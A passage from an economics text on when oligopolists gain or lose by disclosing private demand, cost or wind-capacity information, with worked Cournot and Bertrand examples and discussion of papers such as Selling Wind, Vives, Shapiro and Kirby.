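The hint that silence gives can lead companies with other readings to disclose too. Suppose a survey can read 0.8, 1 or 1.2, and everyone knows A has one. A will show a reading of 0.8, so silence means 1 or 1.2. If the reading is 1, A does better to show it than to let B assume something higher. A would then hide only a reading of 1.2, so B can infer it from A's silence. Economists call this unravelling. In *Strategic Information Revelation*, Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura (1990) gave general conditions under which firms that can certify their statements end up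 revealing everything, along with examples in which they don't.

Unravelling therefore leaves the fertiliser companies no better off than if the ministry had forced them to publish.

Darrough calculated how far unravelling goes when two firms face uncertain demand. With normal demand at 5, a typical deviation of 1 and identical products, a firm publishes any reading from about 7 below normal to 4.9 above it, which covers virtually all readings. If normal demand is only 2 and the products are slightly different, it still publishes 97 per cent of them. The few hidden readings are extreme, and in this version of the model firms hide them only because the model allows negative quantities.

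Those figures assume that a firm can prove bad news as easily as good news, which Darrough notes may not be true. A company can document strong demand with customer orders, but to prove weak demand it has to show that orders do not exist. This matters because a quantity-setting firm wants its rival to believe that demand is weak. If B suspects that A has left out some orders, B will give A's bad news less weight and unravelling may never start.

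### When silence has an innocent explanation

Unravelling also fails when a silent firm may have nothing to report. Suppose that demand is either high or low with equal probability, and that A finds out which only half the time. If A discloses only low demand, its silence could mean either that demand is high or that A doesn't know. B then puts the probability of high demand at two thirds, whereas it would conclude that demand was high if it were certain that A had found out.

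Jansen and Pollak (2014), in *Strategic Disclosure of Demand Information by Duopolists*, solved this model for two firms that may differ in how likely they are to be informed. An equilibrium in which both firms publish low demand and hide high demand exists if the firms are equally likely to be informed, or if the probability of low demand is no more than two thirds. One firm may instead publish high demand and hide low demand when low demand is very likely, that firm is rarely informed, and its rival usually is. The rival expects such a firm to be pessimistic and to produce little. If the firm publishes high demand, the rival learns little new about demand but does learn that the firm will produce more than expected, so the rival cuts back.

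A firm discloses less when its rival thinks it less likely to have a forecast, because its silence may then simply mean it has none. In Darrough's calculations, a firm whose rival thinks it 80 per cent likely to have a forecast publishes about 91 per cent of the forecasts it gets. At 50 per cent it publishes 80 per cent of them, and at 10 per cent only 59 per cent. Jansen (2008), in *Information Acquisition and Strategic Disclosure in Oligopoly*, found that firms that publish selectively may expect higher profits than if they had committed to sharing everything or nothing, particularly when the cost of acquiring information rises slowly enough. Firms in the two-stage game would therefore not always choose to commit in advance if they could wait.

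### Publishing plans instead of forecasts

Some companies publish their production plans. Toyota has regularly announced how many vehicles it plans to produce in the following financial year, and the gold-mining company Newmont publishes production forecasts. BMW gave a figure for expected deliveries of electrified vehicles in its 2021 annual report but stopped the next year. Matsuno (2024), in *Disclosure, Signaling, and First-Mover (Dis)advantage*, uses these cases to introduce a model in which one firm, the leader, has a demand forecast it cannot prove. The leader can publish a production plan but must then stick to it.

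A published plan gives the leader an advantage, because its rival has to adjust to a quantity that is already fixed. But the rival can infer the leader's forecast from the plan, so the leader has to plan a smaller output to persuade its rival that demand is weak. If the leader always had to publish, it would produce and earn less than its rival. Given a choice, a leader concerned with long-run profit publishes its plan only when its forecast is low, and it publishes less often when the two products are closer substitutes.

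A company's investors want to hear about strong demand, but that is the news it would most like to keep from its rivals. Darrough describes this as a conflict between the financial market and the product market. In Matsuno's model, a leader that cares about its current share price may hide its worst forecasts as well as its best, and publish only moderate ones. It never publishes only its high forecasts in equilibrium, because a leader with a lower forecast could copy a high plan to impress investors.

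### Publishing for suppliers

A firm's forecast matters to its suppliers as well as its rivals. A fertiliser company, for example, needs its ammonia supplier to set aside enough capacity. If it sends its survey to the supplier privately, it will be tempted to exaggerate demand, because spare capacity costs the supplier more than it costs the company. The supplier expects this and discounts the forecast.

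Publishing the same forecast can make it credible. Exaggerating would still bring the company more ammonia, but it would also encourage its rival to expand. Understating would hold the rival back but leave the company short of ammonia. When the incentives to exaggerate and understate roughly balance, the company does best to tell the truth. *Public Forecast Information Sharing in a Market with Competing Supply Chains* (Shamir and Shin, 2016) develops this argument for a retailer that cannot convince its manufacturer in private but can do so by announcing its forecast to the manufacturer and its competitors together. Boeing's published forecasts of airliner demand are such an announcement, since Airbus can read them as easily as Boeing's suppliers can.

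Disclosure still gives the company's rival information, so the company gains only if the benefit of a better-prepared supplier exceeds the loss in the product market. In the fertiliser duopoly, that loss is about 0.9 per cent of profit, so the benefit could easily be larger. Retailers can also make a private forecast credible by backing it with an early order, which, unlike public disclosure, keeps the forecast from rivals. Shamir and Shin compare the two methods.

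### Publishing to learn from financial markets

A firm might also publish its forecast to get better information back. In *Disclosure, Competition, and Learning from Asset Prices*, Yang (2018) adds a futures market to the standard duopoly. Futures are contracts that fix a price today for goods delivered later, so their price reflects what traders think the goods will be worth. Each firm observes a different part of the demand for their common product, and speculators observe another part that neither firm can see. Each firm commits to a level of disclosure before receiving any information. The speculators then trade, and the firms see the futures price before choosing their outputs.

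Speculators dislike risk, so they trade cautiously when they are very uncertain about demand. If the firms publish what they know, the speculators face less uncertainty and trade more heavily on their own information. The futures price then reflects more of that information, which helps the firms choose their outputs.

In Cournot competition, a firm that keeps its part of demand private changes its output by half of any news about it and earns a quarter of the variance of that news. If the firm publishes the news, these fractions fall to a third and a ninth. Each firm also earns a ninth of the variance of news that both learn from the futures price. Full disclosure therefore pays only if it increases the variance of what the firm learns from the price by at least 1.25 times the variance of the news it discloses, which requires speculators to know something substantial about demand that the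 firms do not.

Depending on these quantities, the firms in Yang's model may publish all of their information, a blurred version of it or nothing. When much of the trading in the futures market is not based on information, one firm's disclosure can make disclosure more attractive to the other. The model can then have two equilibria, one in which both firms publish and one in which neither does. Both firms earn more when both publish, but neither would start publishing alone. Concealment tends to be the only equilibrium when speculators know little about demand, or when there is so little uninformed trading that the futures price already reflects most of what speculators know.

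## What if the private forecast is about a firm's own capacity, as with wind power?

A wind producer's forecast describes how much that producer itself will be able to sell, whereas each fertiliser company's survey describes demand that both companies face. Kakhbod and colleagues show in *Selling Wind* that making wind producers' forecasts public always raises welfare and sometimes lowers their profits, much as with fertiliser. But the producers lose only in a narrow range of cases, and buyers can lose, although they always gain from public demand forecasts in the standard model.

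### Two producers and an uncertain wind

Two producers sell electricity in a market where the price is 1 minus total output. Wind costs nothing to use. Each producer can sell any amount up to its availability, which is the most its wind allows, and can waste the rest by angling its turbine blades to catch less wind. Availability is either high (H) or low (L). When choosing its output, each producer knows its own availability but not the other's.

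Each producer's availability is high with probability β. The dispersion d, between 0 and 1, measures how independent the two producers' winds are. At d = 0 they always have the same wind, and at d = 1 their winds are independent. Let m = d(1 − β). A producer with high availability believes its rival also has high availability with probability β/(β + m), while a producer with low availability believes its rival has high availability with probability dβ/(β + m). If β and d are both ½, these probabilities are two thirds and one third.

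Kakhbod and colleagues plot hourly output from 2014 to 2016 for wind farms in the area of MISO, the grid operator for much of the American Midwest. One farm's output is a good predictor of a second farm's but is almost useless for predicting a third's.

The model also assumes that L is below 1/3, the ordinary Cournot output, and H is above 1/2, the monopoly output. A producer with low availability therefore sells everything it has, and one with high availability never does. Below, the first is called becalmed and the second windy, though a becalmed producer still has L to sell.

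### Why a windy producer holds back

A windy producer could sell more at no cost, but each extra unit lowers the price of all the others. Its best reply, as before, is half the demand it expects its rival to leave. The rival sells L if becalmed and the same amount as the windy producer, φ, if windy, so

φ = ½[1 − (mL + βφ)/(β + m)].

Solving for φ and writing m out in full gives

φ = [β + (1 − L)(1 − β)d] / [3β + 2(1 − β)d].

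When a windy producer does not know whether its rival is also windy, its output lies between the Cournot output of 1/3 and the best reply to a becalmed rival, (1 − L)/2. With β = ½ and d = 1, this output is 0.4 − 0.2L. If L = 0.1, the producer sells 0.38, compared with 0.45 if it knew its rival was becalmed and 0.333 if it knew its rival was windy too.

A windy producer holds back more when the two winds are more alike, because it then expects its rival to be windy too. In the same example, φ falls from 0.38 to 0.3625 when d is ½ and to 0.333 when d is 0. Kakhbod and colleagues show that greater dispersion raises welfare because producers withhold less and are less often windy or becalmed at the same time. Dispersion raises profit if L is below 2/9 but lowers it if L is above 1/4, so investors may prefer to build near existing farms when society would gain from building farther away.

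### Output and price after disclosure

Suppose now that both producers' availability becomes public before they choose their outputs. If neither has much wind, nothing changes, because both were already selling all they had. If only one is windy, it learns that it can safely sell more and raises its output from φ to (1 − L)/2, an increase of

β(1 − 3L) / [2(3β + 2m)].

If both are windy, each learns that it faces a full competitor and cuts its output from φ to 1/3, a reduction of

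m(1 − 3L) / [3(3β + 2m)].

The table gives the results for β = ½ and d = 1, which make the four combinations of wind equally likely. "One windy" covers two of them, so it has a weight of ½ in the averages.

| L | Wind | Total output | Joint profit | Consumer surplus | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Both windy | 0.760 → 0.667 | 0.1824 → 0.2222 | 0.2888 → 0.2222 | 0.4712 → 0.4444 |
| 0.1 | One windy | 0.480 → 0.550 | 0.2496 → 0.2475 | 0.1152 → 0.1513 | 0.3648 → 0.3988 |
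| 0.1 | Neither | 0.200 | 0.1600 | 0.0200 | 0.1800 |
| 0.1 | Average | 0.480 → 0.492 | 0.2104 → 0.2193 | 0.1348 → 0.1362 | 0.3452 → 0.3555 |
| 0.3 | Both windy | 0.680 → 0.667 | 0.2176 → 0.2222 | 0.2312 → 0.2222 | 0.4488 → 0.4444 |
| 0.3 | One windy | 0.640 → 0.650 | 0.2304 → 0.2275 | 0.2048 → 0.2113 | 0.4352 → 0.4388 |
| 0.3 | Neither | 0.600 | 0.2400 | 0.1800 | 0.4200 |
| 0.3 | Average | 0.640 → 0.642 | 0.2296 → 0.2293 | 0.2052 → 0.2062 | 0.4348 → 0.4355 |

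Disclosure lowers welfare when both producers have wind, because they waste more free electricity than they would without disclosure. It raises welfare when only one has wind, and this gain is larger than the loss because electricity is scarcer.

Publishing capacity forecasts also raises average output and lowers the average price, whereas publishing demand forecasts changes neither. When L is 0.1, a producer with strong wind raises its output by 0.07 if it learns that its rival has little wind, but cuts it by only 0.047 if it learns that its rival has strong wind too. The cut is smaller because the rival also cuts its output, which leaves more of the market to serve.

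However, disclosure makes total output steadier, lowering its variance from 0.039 to 0.031 when L is 0.1, whereas publishing demand forecasts raises the variance. Richter, who studied independent capacities, attributes the fall to the negative correlation that disclosure creates between the two firms' outputs, since a producer with plenty of wind now expands output when its rival has little. For a given average output, steadier output lowers buyers' expected surplus, because their surplus is half the square of total output.

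### When do the producers lose, and when do buyers?

Averaging over the states gives the change in each surplus. All three share a positive factor,

G = β²m(1 − 3L) / [36(β + m)(3β + 2m)²],

and the changes are

- welfare: G[39β + 28m − L(81β + 60m)]
- joint profit: 2G[21β + 16m − L(81β + 60m)]
- consumer surplus: G[L(81β + 60m) − (3β + 4m)].

The first two are results from *Selling Wind*, and subtracting the second from the first gives the third. The welfare change is always positive because L is below 1/3, which keeps its bracket above 12β + 8m. Joint profit rises only if L is below

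L* = [21β + 16d(1 − β)] / [81β + 60d(1 − β)].

Kakhbod and colleagues stress that this threshold, L*, rises with dispersion and falls with β. It hardly moves, though, because it is always a weighted average of 7/27 (0.259) and 4/15 (0.267). Whatever the wind conditions, producers lose from disclosure only if they can still produce more than about three quarters of the Cournot output on low-wind days.

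With β = ½ and d = 1, L* is about 0.262. At L = 0.3, disclosure raises welfare by 0.00069 but lowers joint profit by 0.00029 (about 0.13 per cent). At L = 0.1, it raises welfare by 0.0103 and joint profit by 0.0089 (about 4 per cent). For given β and d, the joint loss is largest when L is midway between L* and 1/3, where it equals β²m/[6(β + m)(81β + 60m)]. This maximum never exceeds 0.00033, or about 0.15 per cent of joint profit.

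The producers lose at high L because, when only one of them is windy, the other loses more than the windy one gains. The windy producer fits its sales better to the market and gains the square of its increase in output. The other loses L times that increase, through the lower price. When L is close to 1/3, the increase is small, so its square is less than L times the increase.

Buyers gain only if L exceeds

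[3β + 4d(1 − β)] / [81β + 60d(1 − β)],

which always lies between 1/27 (0.037) and 1/15 (0.067) and is about 0.050 when β = ½ and d = 1. If L is zero, buyers lose whatever the values of β and d. In the example, their average surplus then falls by 0.0019 while joint profit rises by 0.0206. Producers and buyers both gain when L is between about 0.05 and 0.26.

The MISO data suggest that the lower threshold may matter more than L*. In their plots, Kakhbod and colleagues count a farm's availability as low when it is below 3 per cent of its maximum, which happens in 27 per cent of periods, and as high when it is above 67 per cent. If L and H were in that ratio, L could reach 0.05 only if one producer could supply more than 1.1 in high wind, enough to drive the price to zero by itself. Two owners with one such farm each would gain from disclosure, at buyers' expense. An owner with farms in many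 places has steadier output, so its L is higher.

The profit formula in *Selling Wind* is missing a factor of 1/18, both in the 2018 version by Kakhbod and colleagues and in the 2021 article in *The Energy Journal*. At L = 0.1, the printed formula gives a rise in joint profit of 0.160 instead of 0.0089, on a starting profit of 0.210. The missing factor is positive, so the sign of the change and the value of L* are still right. The 2021 article does correct the 2018 claim that a windy producer's output falls as dispersion rises, which contradicted the paper's own proof.

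### Would the producers disclose on their own?

Kakhbod and colleagues conclude that producers will not always share information about their wind, but they compare only the case where both producers disclose with the case where neither does. Solving their equilibrium conditions for the case where only one producer commits to disclosing gives a different answer.

Suppose that producer A always reveals its availability and B never does. When A has wind, B sells less than it would without the disclosure, which helps A. When A has no wind, B sells more if it has wind itself, which hurts A. The expected profits below, with A's first, are for β = ½, d = 1 and L = 0.3, where disclosure by both lowers joint profit.

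| | B conceals | B discloses |
|---|---|---|
| A conceals | 0.1148, 0.1148 | 0.1144, 0.1150 |
| A discloses | 0.1150, 0.1144 | 0.1147, 0.1147 |

Disclosing is better for A whatever B does, and the same holds for B, so both disclose and earn slightly less than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma that leads to disclosure, whereas the fertiliser companies' incentives lead them not to disclose.

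The incentive to disclose holds for all the values the model allows, as long as β is below 1 and d is above 0. Let p be the probability β/(β + m) that a windy producer's rival is also windy, and let a be A's output when it is windy and the only one to disclose. Against a rival that conceals, A's gain from disclosing is a positive number times

(a + φ)/(4 − p) − L/2.

Both a and φ exceed 1/3, and 4 − p is less than 4, so the first term is above 1/6. L is below 1/3, so the second term is below 1/6. A similar calculation shows that A also gains if B discloses. This agrees with Raith's principle that a firm gains when rivals learn about its own situation.

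A high L therefore gives producers a reason to oppose an industry-wide scheme, but it does not stop each of them from publishing on its own. Under reciprocal access, however, a lone contributor's data would reach nobody, so the two producers could both stay silent, as they prefer.

In practice, owners of wind and solar plants seem reluctant to share their data. Goncalves, Pinson and Bessa, in *Towards Data Markets in Renewable Energy Forecasting*, attribute this to a prisoner's dilemma and propose a marketplace that pays owners for data that make forecasts more accurate. In *Selling Wind*, by contrast, each producer already knows its own availability exactly, so a rival's data only help it predict the rival's output. In a model where a producer's wind readings also helped its rival forecast the rival's own wind, the rival would gain more from them, and the producer might have a reason to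 withhold them.

### More producers and other amounts of wind

Kakhbod and colleagues extend the model to any number of wind producers, but only to study dispersion, not disclosure. Suppose there are three producers, with independent winds and β = ½. When availability is private, a windy producer sells (1 − L)/3, and the Cournot output is ¼. By the same calculation as before, disclosure still raises welfare for every L below ¼, but it lowers joint profit once L is above about 0.171. At L = 0.2, the producers lose 0.0011, or 0.55 per cent of their profit, and welfare rises by 0.0026. Profits and welfare conflict over about a third of the total range of L, up from a fifth with two producers, and the profit losses are larger.

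Richter allows capacity to take any number of values and proves that, if capacities are independent, each firm sells its whole capacity or some limit, whichever is smaller. When the firms are alike and the demand curve is straight or concave, the limit lies between the Cournot and monopoly outputs, as φ does. The result can fail without independence. In one of Richter's examples, the price is 2 minus total output. A firm with capacity 1 knows its rival has none, so it sells 1, as a monopolist would. A firm with capacity 2 knows its rival also has 2, and it sells only 2/3.

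Richter's welfare results, like those in *Selling Wind*, cover two firms with two possible capacities. They match the case β = ½ and d = 1 exactly, but Richter says only that firms gain if demand is "sufficiently large" and that buyers then lose. Under the formulas above, firms gain if the price at zero output is more than 3.8 times the low capacity, and buyers lose if it exceeds about 20 times that capacity.

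Two possible values describe the wind only crudely. If each producer's availability is instead equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1, the limit is 0.354. Disclosure then raises joint profit from 0.2213 to 0.2284, so the producers have no reason to object. It also raises welfare from 0.4022 to 0.4090, but slightly lowers consumer surplus, from 0.1808 to 0.1806.

The result that welfare always rises also depends on H being large. In another of Richter's examples, the price is 5 minus total output and the low capacity is 1. With a high capacity of 5, sharing raises expected welfare from 9.92 to 10.03. With a high capacity of 1.8, sharing lowers welfare to 9.82 and consumer surplus from 4.08 to 3.85. A firm with a capacity of 1.8 sells all of it when it doesn't know its rival's capacity, so it can't expand when it learns that its rival has low capacity. It can cut back when it learns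 that its rival also has high capacity, so sharing can only reduce output. In this example, welfare falls whenever the high capacity is between 1.67 and about 1.89. *Selling Wind* rules out such cases by assuming that H exceeds the monopoly output.

### Real electricity markets

Kakhbod and colleagues prove their disclosure results only for linear demand, although their results on dispersion and welfare hold for any concave demand curve. They also leave out markets where producers sell electricity in advance. A producer that has already sold most of its output has little to gain from a high price on the day, so it has less reason to hold back output.

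Generators in real markets offer a price as well as a quantity. *Auctions with Privately Known Capacities* (Fabra and Llobet, 2021) shows that private information about capacity changes the equilibrium of such an auction in a way that private information about costs does not. An earlier version, *Auctions with Unknown Capacities* (Llobet and Fabra), finds that renewable plants partly mitigate market power compared with conventional ones. *Comparing auction designs where suppliers have uncertain costs and uncertain pivotal status* (Holmberg and Wolak, 2018) finds that more transparency makes electricity auctions more competitive in some circumstances. Suppliers in that paper have private information about costs, so the result supports the welfare finding in *Selling Wind* only indirectly.

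Most power systems also have thermal plants, which burn fuel. When Kakhbod and colleagues add one to their model, dispersion still raises welfare, but they do not repeat the disclosure analysis. A company that owns both kinds of plant would rather hold back its thermal output, which costs money to produce, than its free wind. *Selling Wind* cites earlier work by two of the same economists, with Daron Acemoglu, in which mixed ownership can reduce welfare because wind then lowers prices less. Fabra and Llobet (2024) find instead that firms with mixed portfolios compete harder than specialised ones. The effect of mixed ownership is therefore unsettled, and it affects how much withholding there is for disclosure to correct.

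Disclosure in *Selling Wind* is also automatic and truthful. Kakhbod and colleagues suggest monitoring equipment that publishes its readings, which a public weather service could run. Producers who reported their own wind would have a reason to exaggerate it. At L = 0.1, a producer with little wind earns 0.045 if its rival with strong wind knows the truth, and 0.057 if that rival believes both have strong wind.

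### When the published forecast is wrong

The European Union requires grid operators to publish a forecast of total wind power for each market area. In *Impact of Public Aggregate Wind Forecasts on Electricity Market Outcomes*, Exizidis, Kazempour and colleagues (2017) simulate how errors in that forecast affect a market with strategic producers.

Eight producers compete to supply electricity for one hour in an auction held the day before. All of them own conventional plants, and four also own wind farms, with private forecasts of 200, 350, 450 and 400 megawatts (MW), or 1,400 MW in total. The producers offer their wind at a price of zero and choose the prices for their conventional output. To estimate their rivals' wind, they subtract their own forecast from the published total. A computer program finds each producer's best offers in turn, holding the others' fixed, until no producer wants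 to change its own. The simulation repeats this for published totals from 900 to 1,900 MW, while the private forecasts stay the same.

When the published total is correct, the price of electricity is $18.60 per megawatt-hour (MWh). When the published total is below 1,030 MW, producers expect little wind and a high price, so they offer their power at zero to make sure of selling it. The auction then takes in more wind than they expected, the price falls to zero, and every producer earns nothing or makes a loss.

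Exizidis and colleagues conclude that welfare rises when forecasts are too low and falls when they are too high. But they calculate welfare by subtracting generators' offer prices, not their production costs. Power offered at zero therefore counts as free, even if the plant burns fuel to produce it. The paper lists every plant's costs, so the result can be checked for totals below 1,030 MW.

Buyers in the simulation take all 3,500 MW they can use whether the price is zero or $18.60, because every buyer is willing to pay at least $50 per MWh. Real welfare can therefore change only if production costs change. With the correct forecast, running the conventional plants costs about $17,000. When the published total is below 1,030 MW, the auction leaves out the cheapest plant, which can produce 300 MW at $2 per MWh. Even the cheapest combination of the other plants would cost about $19,700 to run.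 Welfare rises by about $10,000 by the paper's measure, but it falls by at least $2,700 at actual costs. Buyers still gain from the zero price, and their entire gain comes from producers.

In the simulation, producers also treat the published total as exact. In *Selling Wind* they know how reliable their information is, and producers who had often seen the official forecast miss would presumably give it less weight. The simulation has no market without a published forecast, so it can show the losses from errors but not whether publication is worthwhile.

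Exizidis and colleagues repeated the exercise with uncertain wind and uncertain prices on the day of delivery, and found similar patterns in profits and in their measure of welfare. *Sharing wind power forecasts in electricity markets*, an earlier paper by Exizidis, Kazempour and colleagues (2016), starts from a problem that a model with one market cannot include. Operators schedule plants a day ahead using wind forecasts, and a bad forecast can leave the system severely short of power on the day. Better shared forecasts could help avoid such shortages, whether or not producers hold back output.

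## Which kinds of information and competition set profits against welfare?

The companies lose from publication because of four features of the fertiliser market. They can always make another tonne at the same cost, they sell the same product, their surveys describe demand that both face, and they compete by choosing quantities. Changing these features one at a time shows which ones set profits against welfare. Unless stated otherwise, the examples still have two firms with u = 1 and t = ½, and the figures cover only the part of each surplus that depends on information.

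### Rising production costs

Suppose each extra tonne costs more than the last, because a plant near full capacity pays overtime and runs its older equipment. Let a firm's total cost of producing q tonnes be ½λq², so that its marginal cost, the cost of one more tonne, is λq. Kirby (1988) solved the model with this cost function in *Trade associations as information exchange mechanisms*.

A firm now produces only 1/(2 + λ) of the demand it expects its rivals to leave, and a best reply of q earns it (1 + ½λ)q². Repeating the earlier steps gives each firm's profit from information:

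- private forecasts: (1 + ½λ)ut / (2 + λ + (n − 1)t)²
- public forecasts: (1 + ½λ)V / (n + 1 + λ)².

The second is larger when

(1 + λ)² > n(1 + (n − 1)t).

For two firms with t = ½, the right-hand side is 3, so pooling raises profits once λ exceeds about 0.73. At that value, the last tonne a firm makes in a normal year costs it 0.20 and sells for 0.46. The threshold rises to 1.45 for three firms, 2.87 for five and 6.42 for ten, so in a large industry pooling raises profits only if costs rise very steeply.

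At λ = 1, publication raises each firm's profit from 0.0612 to 0.0625, consumer surplus from 0.0612 to 0.0833 and welfare from 0.1837 to 0.2083. As before, one effect of publication hurts the firms. Total output moves by 0.43 for each unit of μ when the surveys are private and by 0.50 when they are public, while a cartel would choose 0.40. This change alone would reduce the firms' combined profit by 0.0077. But when the surveys are private, the two firms also produce different amounts because their survey errors differ, and with rising marginal costs it is cheaper to split the same total equally. Publication removes this difference in output, which saves the firms 0.0102 in total.

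Kirby proved that buyers gain from pooling forecasts for every value of λ. Welfare always rises too. With costs included, welfare is highest when total output changes by n/(n + λ) for each unit change in μ. Without publication, output responds by less than this. Publication brings the response closer to that level and also equalises the firms' outputs.

Kirby tested whether new firms would compete away the gain from pooling by adding a fixed cost and letting firms enter until none makes a profit. In an example with λ = 38, the industry has room for about 5.92 firms with pooling and 5.88 without, so the gain remains in the form of slightly more firms.

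In Kirby's model, firms share information through a trade association with reciprocal access, and no member gains by leaving whenever pooling raises profits. Members can also have reason to stay even when all of them would earn more without the association. With three firms and λ = 1, for example, each earns 0.0469 if nobody shares and 0.0450 if all do, but a firm that leaves while the other two keep sharing earns only 0.0415.

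### Products that differ

Weaker competition between the products has the same effect on profits as rising costs. Let the price of each company's product be a + θ minus its own output minus g times its rival's output. The products are identical at g = 1 and unrelated at g = 0. This is the model in which Vives (1984) found that quantity-setters conceal. For two firms, a cost parameter of λ affects the choice between private and public forecasts exactly as g = 2/(2 + λ) does, because both make a firm's profit depend less on its rival's output relative to its own. The condition for pooling to pay becomes

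g < 2 / (1 + √(2(1 + t))).

The limit falls from 0.83 for nearly uninformative surveys to 0.67 for nearly perfect ones. At t = ½ it is 0.73, as given earlier, and that value matches the threshold for λ only by coincidence.

Pooling forecasts is profitable below this limit because a rival that expands in good years does less damage. At g = ½, the value used earlier in the prisoner's dilemma example, the companies' choices lead to these profits, with A's listed first.

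| | B conceals | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| A conceals | 0.0988, 0.0988 | 0.1217, 0.0800 |
| A publishes | 0.0800, 0.1217 | 0.1067, 0.1067 |

If B conceals its survey, A earns ut/(2 + gt)² from its own survey by concealing it and ut/(2 + g)² by publishing it. Publishing always earns less, because B responds fully to a survey it can read but only by the fraction t to one it has to guess at. If B publishes, A earns a quarter of the variance of the new information in its survey by concealing it and 1/(2 + g)² of that variance by publishing it. Concealing is therefore a dominant strategy for every g above zero.

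Each survey released raises joint profit here but lowers it in the original fertiliser market. The company that releases a survey always loses by doing so, even when joint profit rises.

Consumer surplus also rises, from 0.1235 to 0.1600, and welfare rises from 0.3210 to 0.3733, so compulsory disclosure would benefit both firms and buyers. With steeply rising costs, firms would also conceal their information if anyone could read the published surveys, which is why Kirby's result depends on reciprocal access. Vives concluded that, with substitute products and quantity competition, the market on its own never reaches the best arrangement for welfare.

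With complementary products, such as fertiliser and seed, the incentives reverse. Higher seed sales raise the price farmers will pay for fertiliser, so g is negative, gt is greater than g, and publishing becomes the dominant strategy. According to Vives, the market outcome is then always best for welfare.

### Private costs

In the next case, products are again identical, unit costs again do not vary with output, and everyone knows demand. Each company knows its own unit cost, which differs from the normal level by an amount with variance v, independent of its rival's. The difference could come from a plant's efficiency or the state of its equipment. Shapiro (1986), in *Exchange of Cost Information in Oligopoly*, asked when companies gain by sharing this information.

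Let x be the amount by which a company's cost exceeds the normal level, and y the corresponding amount for its rival. If costs stay private, the company expects its rival to produce the normal amount, so its output is ⅓ − ½x. If both costs are public, its output is ⅓ − ⅔x + ⅓y. The table shows the result when each cost is equally likely to be 0.1 above or below normal.

| Costs | Output of A | Output of B | Total output |
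|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | 0.383 → 0.367 | 0.383 → 0.367 | 0.767 → 0.733 |
| A low, B high | 0.383 → 0.433 | 0.283 → 0.233 | 0.667 → 0.667 |
| Both high | 0.283 → 0.300 | 0.283 → 0.300 | 0.567 → 0.600 |

Disclosure moves production to the lower-cost company. In the middle row, 0.05 of output moves to a company whose cost is 0.2 lower. This saves 0.01 but doesn't change the price, so buyers get none of the saving. Average output is also unchanged, but buyers now get less than before when costs are low and more when costs are high. The variance of total output therefore falls from v/2 to 2v/9, which lowers consumer surplus.

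Averaging over all costs gives the changes:

- joint profit rises from v/2 to 10v/9, a gain of 11v/18
- consumer surplus falls from v/4 to v/9, a loss of 5v/36
- welfare rises from 3v/4 to 11v/9, a gain of 17v/36.

Disclosing private costs thus benefits firms and hurts buyers, the reverse of disclosing demand surveys, though both raise welfare. Sharing wind producers' capacity forecasts often has the same effects as disclosing costs, but it can also lower joint profit, which cost disclosure never does in this model.

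Each company would also publish its cost whether or not its rival did. If B conceals, A earns 0.44v from its information by publishing and 0.25v by concealing. If B publishes, A earns 0.56v by publishing and 0.36v by concealing. A low-cost company gains from publishing because its rival expects it to expand and cuts back. A high-cost company loses by revealing its cost, but it sells less, so the loss is smaller. Shapiro found that, with linear demand and quantity competition, an industry-wide exchange is the only outcome in the core, meaning the only one that no group of firms could improve on by breaking away.

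The result can hold even when the firms' costs are correlated. Suppose the two costs have a correlation of ½, perhaps because both plants burn natural gas, and each firm still knows its own cost exactly. Disclosure still benefits the firms and hurts buyers, but the firms' joint gain shrinks from 0.61v to 0.35v and the buyers' loss from 0.14v to 0.07v.

### Competition on price

In Bertrand competition, firms set prices and supply whatever buyers order. If their products are identical, they undercut each other until the price equals cost and no firm profits from its forecast, so price competition matters here only when products differ. Prices are then strategic complements, meaning that a firm's best reply to a higher rival price is to raise its own.

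Keep the common demand forecasts and the product demand with g = ½. A company's price now moves by

(1 − g)t / (2 − gt)

for each unit of its own survey when the surveys are private, and by (1 − g)/(2 − g) for each unit of μ when they are public. Profits from information are as follows.

| | B conceals | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| A conceals | 0.0544, 0.0544 | 0.0880, 0.0741 |
| A publishes | 0.0741, 0.0880 | 0.0988, 0.0988 |

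Publishing is a dominant strategy, as Vives found for price competition between substitutes. If firm A's survey shows strong demand and A publishes it, firm B raises its price, which sends customers to A.

The same change hurts buyers. If both surveys read 1.2 in a market where normal demand is 1, publication raises both prices from 0.362 to 0.378. If both read 0.8, it lowers them from 0.305 to 0.289. Publication therefore raises the price in the years when people buy most, whereas under quantity competition it lowers the price in those years. The firms together gain 0.0887, buyers lose 0.0973, and welfare falls by 0.0086.

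Welfare falls because publication makes prices move more with demand. Production costs nothing in this example, so the efficient price is zero however strong demand is, and any movement of prices with demand is a distortion. Vives accordingly found that firms' information has a positive social value under quantity competition and a negative one under price competition.

Publication also brings an offsetting gain by ending the differences between the two companies' prices that survey errors cause. With private surveys, these differences lead some buyers to switch to the product they like less because it is cheaper. In the example, ending them raises welfare by 0.0204, but the larger common price swings lower it by 0.0290. The differences do more harm when buyers switch easily, and at t = ½ publication raises welfare once g exceeds about 0.69. This fits Vives's finding that the market outcome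 under price competition may be optimal if the products are good substitutes. Buyers lose from publication at every value of g.

The effects of sharing information differ when each firm's forecast concerns only demand for its own product. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026) studies price-setting firms whose sales depend on a private demand shock, their own price (with slope ½) and each rival's price (with slope r). If firms learn anything about each other's shocks, expected profit and total surplus rise and consumer surplus falls, although average prices and quantities stay the same. The rise in total surplus is a quarter of the sum of the expected squared changes in the firms' prices.

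With two firms, r = ¼ and shocks of variance 1, publishing both shocks raises joint profit by 0.209, lowers consumer surplus by 0.171 and raises welfare by 0.038. A firm with strong demand charges a high price, so some of its buyers switch to its rival. Once the rival knows about the strong demand, it raises its own price too, and fewer buyers switch. The narrower gap between the prices raises welfare by 0.135, which is more than the 0.097 lost because both prices now move more with overall demand.

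Sakai (2016), in *Information Exchanges among Firms and Their Welfare Implications (Part Ⅲ)*, reports that sharing private demand information benefits producers and society but harms consumers under both price and quantity competition. Under price competition, Sakai attributes part of the change to a closer match between each firm's price and its own demand, which transfers money from buyers to firms without changing total welfare. Under quantity competition, a closer match between output and demand benefits firms without directly harming buyers.

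Private costs are the one case in which disclosure harms both firms and consumers. Under price competition with g = ½, publishing both firms' costs lowers joint profit by 0.039v, consumer surplus by 0.025v and welfare by 0.064v. If firm A discloses a low cost, its rival expects A to charge little and cuts its own price, so A loses sales on which it would have earned a wide margin. If A discloses a high cost, the rival raises its price, but A earns only a thin margin on the extra sales. The loss outweighs the gain, so each firm conceals its cost.

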